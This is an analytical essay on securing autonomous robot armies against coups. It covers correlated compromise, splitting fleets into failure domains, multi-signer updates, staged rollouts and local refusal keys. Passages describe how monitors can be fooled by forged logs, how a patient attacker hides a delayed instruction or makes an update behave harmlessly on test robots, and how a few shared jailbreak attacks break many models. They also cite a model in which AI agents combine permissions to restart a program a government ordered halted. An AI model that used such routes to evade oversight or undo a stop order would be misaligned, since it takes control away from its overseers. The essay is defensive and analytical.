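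Not every police bribe turns an enforcer. A driver who pays an officer to overlook drunk driving turns him for a few minutes, but a shopkeeper who has to pay before the police will investigate a burglary gets only what they already owed her, without turning anyone. Abolishing both kinds of payment would improve millions of lives and might have little effect on the risk of a coup. It would also remove a means of escape under cruel governments, whose victims have sometimes bribed guards to let them through.

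### A larger prize

People who expect corruption to rise can accept that robots don't take bribes. They argue that one successful compromise gives the attacker the whole fleet, that the cost of a compromise grows more slowly than the fleet does, and that attackers put more effort into more valuable targets. There are also many possible attackers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the machines, and politicians who want to stay in office unlawfully.

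If 1% of soldiers would turn in an ordinary year, replacing them with a single fleet raises the average number of enforcers turned only if p, the yearly chance of a successful compromise, is above 1%. For a force of 10,000, the average doubles from 100 to 200 if p is 2% and halves to 50 if p is 0.5%. Falling costs and a more tempting target both raise p, while better protection of the control point lowers it.

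The low cost per robot is available only to someone who can pay to compromise the whole fleet. A driver who bribes a traffic officer with $5 can't pay $1 million, the lowest compromise cost in the earlier comparison of the two routes. Automation therefore excludes almost everyone who corrupts enforcers now and leaves foreign states, rich criminals and insiders. There are far fewer of them, and they would attack less often, but they are also the most likely to want a whole army.

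That makes a rise in the average possible, but not necessarily likely. A forecast would need the yearly chance of a compromise, which nobody has measured for any armed fleet.

### The loss that a larger fleet does not dilute

The third prediction, that corruption gathers into rare large events, can be right whether average corruption rises or falls. Its premises are that small payments to individual enforcers disappear, that a shared control point makes it possible to lose the whole fleet at once, and that this does more harm than losing the same number of enforcers separately. A state that can dismiss 100 corrupt soldiers a year for a century may have no chance to remove 10,000 compromised robots that surround its parliament on a single day.

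Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this for their financial agents. In their model, each agent's loss has two parts. One is its own bad luck, which is independent of everyone else's. The other is a shared shock, which happens with probability p_s and costs each agent M on average. They measure danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5% of years. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

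M × p_s ÷ (size of the worst share) + average loss from bad luck

provided the shock is no more common than the worst share. The number of agents does not appear in the formula. Bad luck averages out in a large fleet, so a bad year is hardly worse than an ordinary one. The shared shock hits all the agents in the same year and does not average out.

Applied to robots, suppose that either each one turns independently with a 1% chance a year, or they all turn together with a 1% chance a year. The average share turned in the worst 5% of years is then:

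| Robots | If they turn independently | If they turn together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02% | 20% |

The 20% is the average loss over the five worst years in a hundred, with every robot lost in one of those years and none in the other four. Buying more robots makes losses more predictable in the independent fleet, but not in the fleet exposed to a shared shock. If attackers also try harder when the fleet is larger, the shock becomes more likely and the figures in the second column rise with the number of robots. Nagaraj and Lee call such a fleet "anti-diversifiable".

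They also argue that monitoring can't prevent an irreversible act. If such acts happen at random, at an average rate of Λ a year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−ΛT). At a rate of one per century, that is 9.5% over ten years. In their model, a monitor can respond only once the act has begun, and the act is instantaneous, so adding monitors or making them faster doesn't change that probability. Only removing the agent's ability to perform the act lowers it. Nagaraj and Lee say trading firms already take this approach by blocking oversized orders before they reach the exchange, since a completed trade can't be reversed.

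Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the act is instantaneous. Monitoring can help if there is time to detect and stop the act before it is complete. They count a deliberate delay, such as a waiting period before a payment becomes final, as prevention, because someone has to build it in beforehand.

### From banks to armies

The result about shared shocks applies fairly well to machine enforcers, because it depends only on many machines suffering from the same event. In finance, both accidents and attacks contribute to the shock, since a faulty update can lose money at every bank that installs it. An accident like CrowdStrike's could disable a robot fleet, but it would be very unlikely to turn the fleet against the state. The chance of a shared shock that turns enforcers therefore comes almost entirely from deliberate attacks, and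 the attackers will choose the worst moment for the state.

An average loss is also less informative for an army than for a bank. For a bank, losing 20% of its money is about twice as bad as losing 10%. But a government that loses control of 10% of its robots may defeat them with the rest, while one that loses 60% may fall. The 20% in the table is an average over years in which the government either keeps its whole fleet or loses all of it.

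The argument about monitoring applies only partly here. A robot can shoot a minister in less than a second, and that is as final as any trade. Seizing a capital takes hours, and governing it takes much longer. In August 1991, plotters held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, for three days before their coup collapsed and he returned to Moscow. A state that monitors its robots too slowly to prevent an assassination may still have time to stop a coup.

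How quickly a monitor can act depends on how often it checks and how much each check reveals. With the values in Nagaraj and Lee's example of a trading agent, a monitor that avoids frequent false alarms needs about 35 checks on average before it can raise the alarm. That takes 3.5 seconds at ten checks a second and 35 minutes at one check a minute. A robot that points its gun at its own officers is far more obvious than a suspicious pattern of trades, so one check may be enough. Robots that slowly gather near a palace could be harder to tell from an ordinary patrol.

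Monitors can also fail together. Nagaraj and Lee point out that if all monitors read the same log, forging it deceives them all. A commander who tracks the fleet on a map from its command server has the same weakness. An intruder who controls the server can make the map show every robot at its usual post, whereas a soldier at the palace gate would see that the robots there had moved and could report it by radio.

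The financial model also assumes that each agent does harm as soon as the shock arrives. A plotter must first put the robots to use, which lowers M, but buying more robots still does not dilute the loss.

Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative, so their paper supports only a claim about the shape of the risk. A defence ministry couldn't use it to work out whether the yearly chance of losing its fleet is one in 50 or one in 50,000.

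### Human forces also fail together

Defenders of automation can reply that the comparison so far is too favorable to soldiers. An army whose soldiers defect independently, so that it loses 100 people a year, give or take 10, has probably never existed. Iraq's garrison in Mosul, the Afghan army and the Syrian army all collapsed in cascades. If soldiers' defections are already highly correlated, running machines on a shared model may add little correlation.

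Nagaraj and Lee's own mathematics supports this reply. They consider a fleet in which every agent runs a different model and no shock hits them all, but each agent partly copies the others. Let λ be the share of the others' average behaviour that an agent adds to its own. Copying changes the agents' average level from m to m/(1 − λ). Nagaraj and Lee show that if λ rises under stress, losses across the fleet rise and fall together, and adding agents does not average out this shared movement.

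The same equation crudely models desertion in an army. Suppose 1% of soldiers would desert for reasons of their own. In calm times, with λ at 0.5, copying raises desertion to 2%. In a crisis, when soldiers have little other information and watch one another closely, λ might reach 0.98, and half the army would desert. This increase comes from soldiers paying more attention to one another, without any bribes or shared software.

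In an army prone to collapse, automation might make units less likely to fail together. Robots would not have abandoned Aleppo on hearing that the next town was lost. But in a force whose soldiers rarely desert and would refuse an unlawful order, replacing them with machines that share one control point could make units much more likely to fail together.

Two forces can have the same average correlation between their members but very different chances of a mass defection. Suppose an army has 100 garrisons of 100 soldiers, and each garrison has a 1% chance per year of turning as a unit, independently of the others. The average correlation between two soldiers is about 0.01, and the army loses an average of 100 soldiers a year, with a standard deviation of about 100. Now suppose a fleet has 10,000 robots. In 99 years out of 100, each robot has a 1% chance of turning, independently of the others.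 In the remaining year, the robots are linked and have a 1% chance of all turning together. The average, standard deviation and correlation are practically the same as for the army. But all the robots turn together about once in 10,000 years, while the chance that even half the garrisons turn in the same year is negligible.

Human and machine failures also differ in their causes and in what the plotter gains. A cascade usually needs a visible reason to think the government is losing. Syrian soldiers, for example, could see the rebels advancing on Damascus. A compromise can give the plotter a fleet at full strength, even when the government is popular and its borders are peaceful. Intelligence officers who look for low morale or discontented colonels would find no warning.

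Soldiers who give up together mostly go home. Few of them attack their own government on the orders of whoever frightened them, and Dumouriez's troops refused to do so even for their own general. A plotter with full control of compromised robots can make them attack as easily as he can make them stand still. Even if the two kinds of failure were equally likely, compromised machines could give a plotter an army, while soldiers giving up together usually only leaves the state without one.

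Soldiers often abandon a government because they think it is brutal, corrupt or finished, whereas a stolen signing key works equally well against a good government and a bad one. The possibility of being abandoned gives rulers a reason to behave better. It is an imperfect check, since the troops who fled Mosul left the city to the Islamic State, which was worse.

Automation can also add the risk of a fleet-wide compromise without removing the risk that soldiers will defect or give up. A state that keeps soldiers beside its robots still has to maintain the soldiers' morale, and news that the robots had been turned against the state would give the soldiers a strong reason to give up. Failures could also cascade among robots that adjust their behaviour to match nearby robots, even if the robots came from different makers.

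### What quiet years can show

A government that has run a robot army for ten years without losing it will be tempted to conclude that the army is safe. Suppose the yearly chance of a fleet-wide compromise is p and each year is independent. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest yearly chance that n quiet years do not rule out at that level. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for a small p the bound is approximately

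p = 3/n

| Quiet years | Upper bound on the yearly chance | Chance of a run this quiet if the true yearly chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

At ten years the approximation gives 30%, slightly above the exact bound of 26%. The true yearly chance could be far lower. After ten years without a seizure, we still can't tell a fleet that someone will probably seize within five years from one that should last for centuries. Showing by experience alone that the yearly chance is below 1% would take about 300 such years.

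Bribery among independent soldiers is much easier to measure than the compromise of a whole fleet. If 1% of 10,000 soldiers turn each year and investigators find every case, one year of data puts the rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%. In practice investigators miss many cases, and the rate is little help in estimating the risk of a cascade, but there are still cases to count. Surveys also measure police bribery, usually to within two or three percentage points for a whole national sample. A state that replaces its officers with one fleet may have less corruption but lose its best way to measure it.

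Pooling experience from several countries helps if their risks are independent. Thirty countries that each run a fleet for ten years provide 300 fleet-years, enough to lower the bound to 1%. But if all 30 buy their robots from one company and depend on its update server, a single compromise could reach every fleet, and their combined experience counts as little more than ten fleet-years.

Even 3/n is valid only if the future resembles the past. The early years of a robot army are probably its safest, because the fleet is still too small to be worth an expensive attack. Attackers' tools also improve, so a fleet that was secure in 2020 might not be secure in 2026.

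A year without incident may not have been safe, either. If an intruder is already inside, as happened at SolarWinds, and is waiting for a crisis, the owner sees each year of waiting as another year in which the machines worked properly.

Owners can learn how secure a fleet is faster by paying people to attack it than by waiting for real attacks. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is about 10%. If 300 all fail, it is about 1%. A ministry could run 300 attempts in a few years. But attempts by one team using the same methods are not independent, and a real attacker may know a method that the team does not, or may have bribed one of its members.

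## Dividing a fleet so that one compromise is not enough

In 2003 seven security experts warned in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues) that Microsoft's dominance had made the internet fragile. Most office computers ran Windows, so an attack that worked on one could work on nearly all of them. Less than three years later, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced that its next version of Windows would scramble its code so that an attack built for one computer would be less likely to work on another.

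Scrambling is a cheap way to make identical machines differ, but it protects only against attacks that exploit a flaw in a program. A robot with scrambled code still accepts any update that carries a valid signature. To stop someone with one stolen key from turning every robot, the owner has to divide the control points too.

Forethought recommends that armies buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could stage a coup by subverting its own products. The suppliers must also rely on different AI developers, because a developer whose models designed or ran all the robots could subvert them all. Finally, no one person should direct enough of the force to seize power. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, or orders to a large group could require approval from several people. Dividing the force resembles how rulers counterbalance a regular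 army with a separate guard.

### The odds with four parts

Suppose a fleet has a 1% chance per year of a compromise that turns all of it. The state replaces it with four equal failure domains, groups of machines that a single compromise can turn together. Each domain has its own supplier, model, signing key and command server, and an independent 1% chance per year of compromise.

The chance that all four avoid compromise for the year is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so the chance of losing at least one is 3.9%. The chance of losing exactly one is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³, or 3.88%. The chance of losing two or more, and so at least half the force, is therefore about 0.06%.

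The domains may still depend on something in common. The common-cause fraction is the share of a domain's compromises that also reach every other domain. If it is 10%, each domain's 1% chance of compromise splits into a 0.9% chance of a separate compromise and a 0.1% chance of one that reaches every domain.

| In a given year | One fleet | Four independent domains | Four domains, 10% common cause |
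|---|---|---|---|
| Some part turned | 1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Half or more turned | 1% | 0.06% | 0.15% |
| Everything turned | 1% | One in 100 million | 0.1% |
| Average share turned | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Dividing the fleet leaves the average loss unchanged, but it makes small losses more common and large ones rarer by reducing the correlation between robots. Whether this helps the state depends on how much of the force a plotter needs. Four independent domains cut his chances by a factor of 17 if he needs half the force, but nearly quadruple them if a quarter is enough because the rest would stand by. Each domain should therefore be smaller than the smallest force that could win, which is impractical if 60 robots could overthrow the state. The robots in the uncompromised domains also need standing orders to resist.

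Even a small common-cause fraction removes most of the protection that dividing the force gives against total loss. If the fraction is 10%, the chance of losing everything is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100 million, and splitting the force into 40 domains would not lower it further.

Smaller suppliers may also be worse at security, and the army loses the advantage of a single carefully checked configuration. If each of four independent domains had a 2% yearly chance of compromise instead of 1%, the average share turned would double, but the chance of losing half or more would be only 0.23%. That chance would return to 1% only if each domain's chance of compromise rose to about 4.2%.

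### What the attacker pays

In the earlier comparison, a successful compromise of 20,000 robots cost $50 million on average. If the same force is split evenly among four suppliers, each as hard to break into as the original one, $50 million turns only 5,000 robots, and the cost per robot rises from $2,500 to $10,000. Turning half the force requires compromising two suppliers, which costs $100 million.

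But the owner now has four control points to protect. In the earlier example, spending an extra $80 million on one control point raised the cost of a successful compromise to $90 million. Split four ways, the same budget raises it to only $60 million for each supplier. A plotter then pays $60 million for a quarter of the force, $120 million for half and $240 million for all of it. Compared with spending the whole budget on a single fleet, division makes half the force a third more expensive to turn, but it also lets the plotter gain a useful foothold, a quarter of the force, for a third less.

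Compromising several domains also takes time, and the plotter has to keep each one secret while working on the next. Suppose he compromises one every three months, and the owner has a 5% chance each month of discovering each domain he already holds. By the time he has the fourth, he has held the first for nine months, the second for six and the third for three. The chance that all three are still undiscovered is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. Dividing the fleet therefore makes compromising all of it a little more like bribing soldiers one at a time, because the risk of discovery grows with each domain he adds.

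The attacker can avoid all this by compromising something the four domains share, such as a chip, an operating system, a signature scheme, a maintenance contractor or an official who can send orders to every robot. He might then pay $70 million for the whole force instead of $240 million. An engineer estimating how often pumps break down together can treat the common-cause fraction as a property of the pumps. But a fraction of 10% is likely to be too low for an attacker who wants the whole force, because he will look for the shared weakness first.

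### Programs that fail together

Safety engineers assumed that separately built software fails independently long before robot armies became a concern. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run only once in a million.

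In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another, heavily tested version.

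Six of the programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of cases, the chance of eight independent failures coinciding on even one of a million cases would have been less than one in 5,000. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which suggests that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

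Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had involved. One fair objection is that most of the students had little professional experience, and a robot supplier's engineers would have more. But the experiment used random test cases, while an attacker chooses his input deliberately, so he can exploit a shared flaw that a random test would trigger only once in a million runs.

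An army also cannot establish independence by watching its own fleet. Two independent domains with a 1% yearly risk each should both be compromised in the same year only once in 10,000 years. By the rule for quiet years given earlier, it would take 30,000 quiet years to show from experience alone that the joint risk is that low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion at NASA about software that must almost never fail. They found that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify it either.

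Knight and Leveson also describe systems that fall back to a safe state when two programs disagree. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings, and disconnected the system if they disagreed for long. Swedish railways set signals to red when their two programs gave different results. An army could likewise put two suppliers' models in every robot and have it freeze if they disagreed. If each model has a 1% yearly risk of being compromised and the risks are independent, the chance that someone turns the fleet falls to 0.01%, because the attacker needs both models. But the attacker can now freeze the whole fleet by compromising either one, which has a chance of about 2%. This makes the design a poor choice against a plotter who has his own soldiers and only needs the robots to do nothing.

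### Models that make the same mistakes

Writing five separate versions of a program used to cost about five times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models write code cheaply. Whether those versions differ enough to help depends on how differently the models behave.

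*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An army will presumably want the most accurate models it can get, which are also the most likely to share errors.

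A ministry that buys models from different companies may get less variety than the number of suppliers suggests. A Google model and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, so part of this correlation comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, which make all three models wrong in the same direction. The agreement on multiple-choice questions is better evidence of shared tendencies.

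Shared errors also make AI systems from different developers less able to monitor one another, which Forethought lists as a benefit of having several developers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) studied security flaws rather than wrong exam answers, which is closer to the risk a divided fleet faces. They counted how many distinct attacks it takes to break every model in a group. A model counted as broken if it gave a harmful answer to a request it should have refused. They searched for one altered request that would break as many models as possible, set the broken models aside, and repeated the search on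 the rest.

They then trained the same models on the outputs of a single "teacher" model, a common and cheap way to improve a model known as distillation, and counted again. The first teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and the second was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The averages cover 100 harmful requests:

| Models in the group | Share to break | Before | After the first teacher | After the second teacher |
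|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, from five developers | All | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Eight, from five developers | Half | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Six, from two developers | All | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Six, from two developers | Half | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

If an owner paid for eight different models, a plotter could break the group with fewer than four attacks on average. A plotter who needed only half of the six-model group could usually compromise that many with one attack, even before the shared training.

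Part of the fall may come from individual models getting weaker rather than more alike. But in a separate group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of them fell by 15%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5.3%. The search could also have missed more efficient attacks, so the true number of attacks needed may be lower.

These counts are limited evidence about robots. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the models' inner workings, and tested only models that anyone can download. An army would keep its weights secret, although someone could steal them. The six models had no safety training, which probably made them easy to break. An attacker who gets one harmful answer from a model also hasn't gained command of it.

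The same researchers also trained groups of 20 small programs to recognise handwritten digits. Groups whose members differed in basic design took substantially more attacks to break than groups whose members shared a design and differed only in their training or starting values. Robots of different brands may still be vulnerable to largely the same attacks if their models learned from one teacher model, so a ministry that wants independent models should ask suppliers which designs, data and teacher models they used.

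### Several signers for each update

An owner can also make a single fleet harder to take over by requiring several people or offices to sign each update. Suppose two signers hold separate keys, and each attempt to steal a key costs $10 million and works one time in five. If the thief can keep the first key while he tries for the second, the average cost of taking the fleet is $100 million, compared with $50 million if one key were enough. If the owner notices every failed attempt and replaces both keys, the thief has to start again each time, and the average cost rises to $300 million.

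More signers also mean more delay. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each signer in a given month, and each signer has a 5% chance of being unreachable when an urgent repair is ready.

| Signatures required | Chance an attacker can sign | Chance an urgent repair has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single signer | 10% | 5% |
| All three of three | 0.1% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |

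Requiring any two of three signatures is better than a single signer on both counts. It is also better than requiring all three if the owner often needs urgent repairs. Thiergart and colleagues propose splitting keys cryptographically so that no one person holds a whole key. They also repeat advice from NIST, the US standards institute, to consider rotating the signers, which makes collusion harder, and to weigh the danger of waiting for two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response.

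These figures assume that the signers check independently. The SolarWinds intruders altered the program before the company signed it, and three signers who checked the same altered copy would all have approved it. Each signer should instead build the software from the source code on separate equipment and compare the results.

If one AI model writes an update, reviews it and recommends approval to three busy officials, someone who compromises that model may get all three signatures. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. DeBardeleben adds that an AI system does not risk losing a career or going to prison. Those risks are part of what makes a human signer expensive to bribe.

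### Releasing updates in stages

To limit the damage from an update like CrowdStrike's, a robot owner could send each update to 200 of its 20,000 robots on the first day, to 2,000 by the third day, and to the rest after a week. If a malicious update has visible effects immediately, the attacker gains control of only 200 robots, and a $50 million compromise costs $250,000 per robot.

A careful plotter could set the hidden instruction to take effect a month later, when every robot would have it. Staging the update would then expose him only to the risk that somebody notices the instruction during the first week. Staging therefore works better against accidents and hurried attackers than against patient ones. The owner should also choose the first 200 robots at random each time, because a plotter who knows which ones are in the test group can make the update run harmlessly on them.

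Repairs go through the same stages. Attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw, and AI can quickly turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Staging a repair over a week would leave 90% of the robots open to such an exploit for several days. The owner can let urgent repairs skip the stages, but a plotter with the signing key will then mark his own update as urgent. The owner could therefore require more signatures for any update that skips the stages, so that a plotter would need more keys to use this route.

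### Robots that can refuse

A robot's owner can build it to reject remote changes unless someone standing next to it agrees, for instance by turning a physical key. If 200 local officers each hold the key for 100 robots, an intruder who controls the update server cannot take over any of the robots by himself. He also has to persuade, deceive or bribe the officers one at a time.

In practice the intruder would try to deceive the officers. An officer can't read a file of model weights, and someone who approves a genuine update every month will approve a false one too. If 95% of them approve it without checking, the intruder still gets 19,000 robots. Officers need information that doesn't come through the update server. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as training ends, and keeping copies in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short number computed from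 the weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. An officer who compares an update's fingerprint with one received by another route can detect changes made after training, but not a loyalty trained in beforehand.

Dividing the fleet makes patching slow and uneven. If a tenth of the officers are a month late with a patch, 2,000 robots remain vulnerable for that month. The robots are also harder to coordinate, since neighbouring units may be running different software versions.

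Local refusal also brings back some of the risks of human soldiers. An officer who can block unlawful orders can also block lawful ones, and a disloyal officer could keep 100 robots out of the government's reach. If a plotter has already turned a unit, the block on remote changes also stops the owner from repairing it. The remote off-switch proposed by Forethought would let the owner shut the unit down even if someone had altered its weights, because the switch would be built into the machine separately from the AI model. But anyone who seized a switch that covered the whole force could disable all of it, so each domain needs its own.

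### When safe permissions combine

A stop order is useful only if the robots stay stopped. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) show how a system can undo a lawful stop even when no single part can do so alone. They model a computing service run by five AI agents, each with a limited job, just after the government has ordered it to halt one dangerous program. They worked out by hand every state that the agents' permissions allow.

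No agent can restart the program alone, but two or three can do it together. The scheduling agent may classify the program as critical and create a standby copy, which the stop doesn't cover because it applies only to copies that existed when the government issued it. The continuity agent, whose job is to keep critical services running, may then start the new copy. In another sequence, the planning agent marks the program as critical, and the cyber-defence agent flags that the official who ordered the stop is not on an approved list. The flag cancels the stop, and the continuity agent restarts the original program.

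Each step follows the rules, and no agent has to intend the result. Of the 31 possible combinations of agents, ten can defeat the stop. The government in the model also grants four emergency permissions, each for a sensible reason. No permission is dangerous alone, but seven of the 16 possible sets are. In each dangerous pair, different offices approved the two permissions, so neither office would have seen the problem.

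A robot fleet could have the same weakness. An army might have one system that replaces robots that go offline, another that decides which patrols are essential, and a third that suspends the accounts of officers who behave suspiciously. Together they might put robots back on the street after the government had ordered them off. Dividing duties among more systems doesn't prevent this, nor does dividing them among suppliers if the boundaries are in the wrong place. In the model, the scheduling and continuity agents belong to the same failure domain, so compromising that domain would be enough.

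Sahoo and Shenk find that better monitoring and a separate login for officials let the government see the violation and stop the program again, but the continuity agent can still restart it. The reliable remedy is to restrict restarts. A stop must override every other rule, apply to copies and successors, and hold when a machine can't reach the register to check whether the stop is still in force. But if the register fails, legitimate machines can't restart either, and an enemy could easily disable an army whose robots stayed off whenever they lost contact.

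Forbidding any agent from acting on a condition it created itself also helps, because it increases the number of agents needed to defeat a stop, but it does not by itself make the system safe. Before deploying anything, an army can check whether all its systems together could defeat a stop if they used every permission they have. If they can't, no smaller combination can, because in this model an extra permission never makes a violation harder.

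The model contains no experiment, and its agents follow fixed rules instead of learning or planning. It shows that such combinations can exist in one invented system but does not measure how common they are in real ones.
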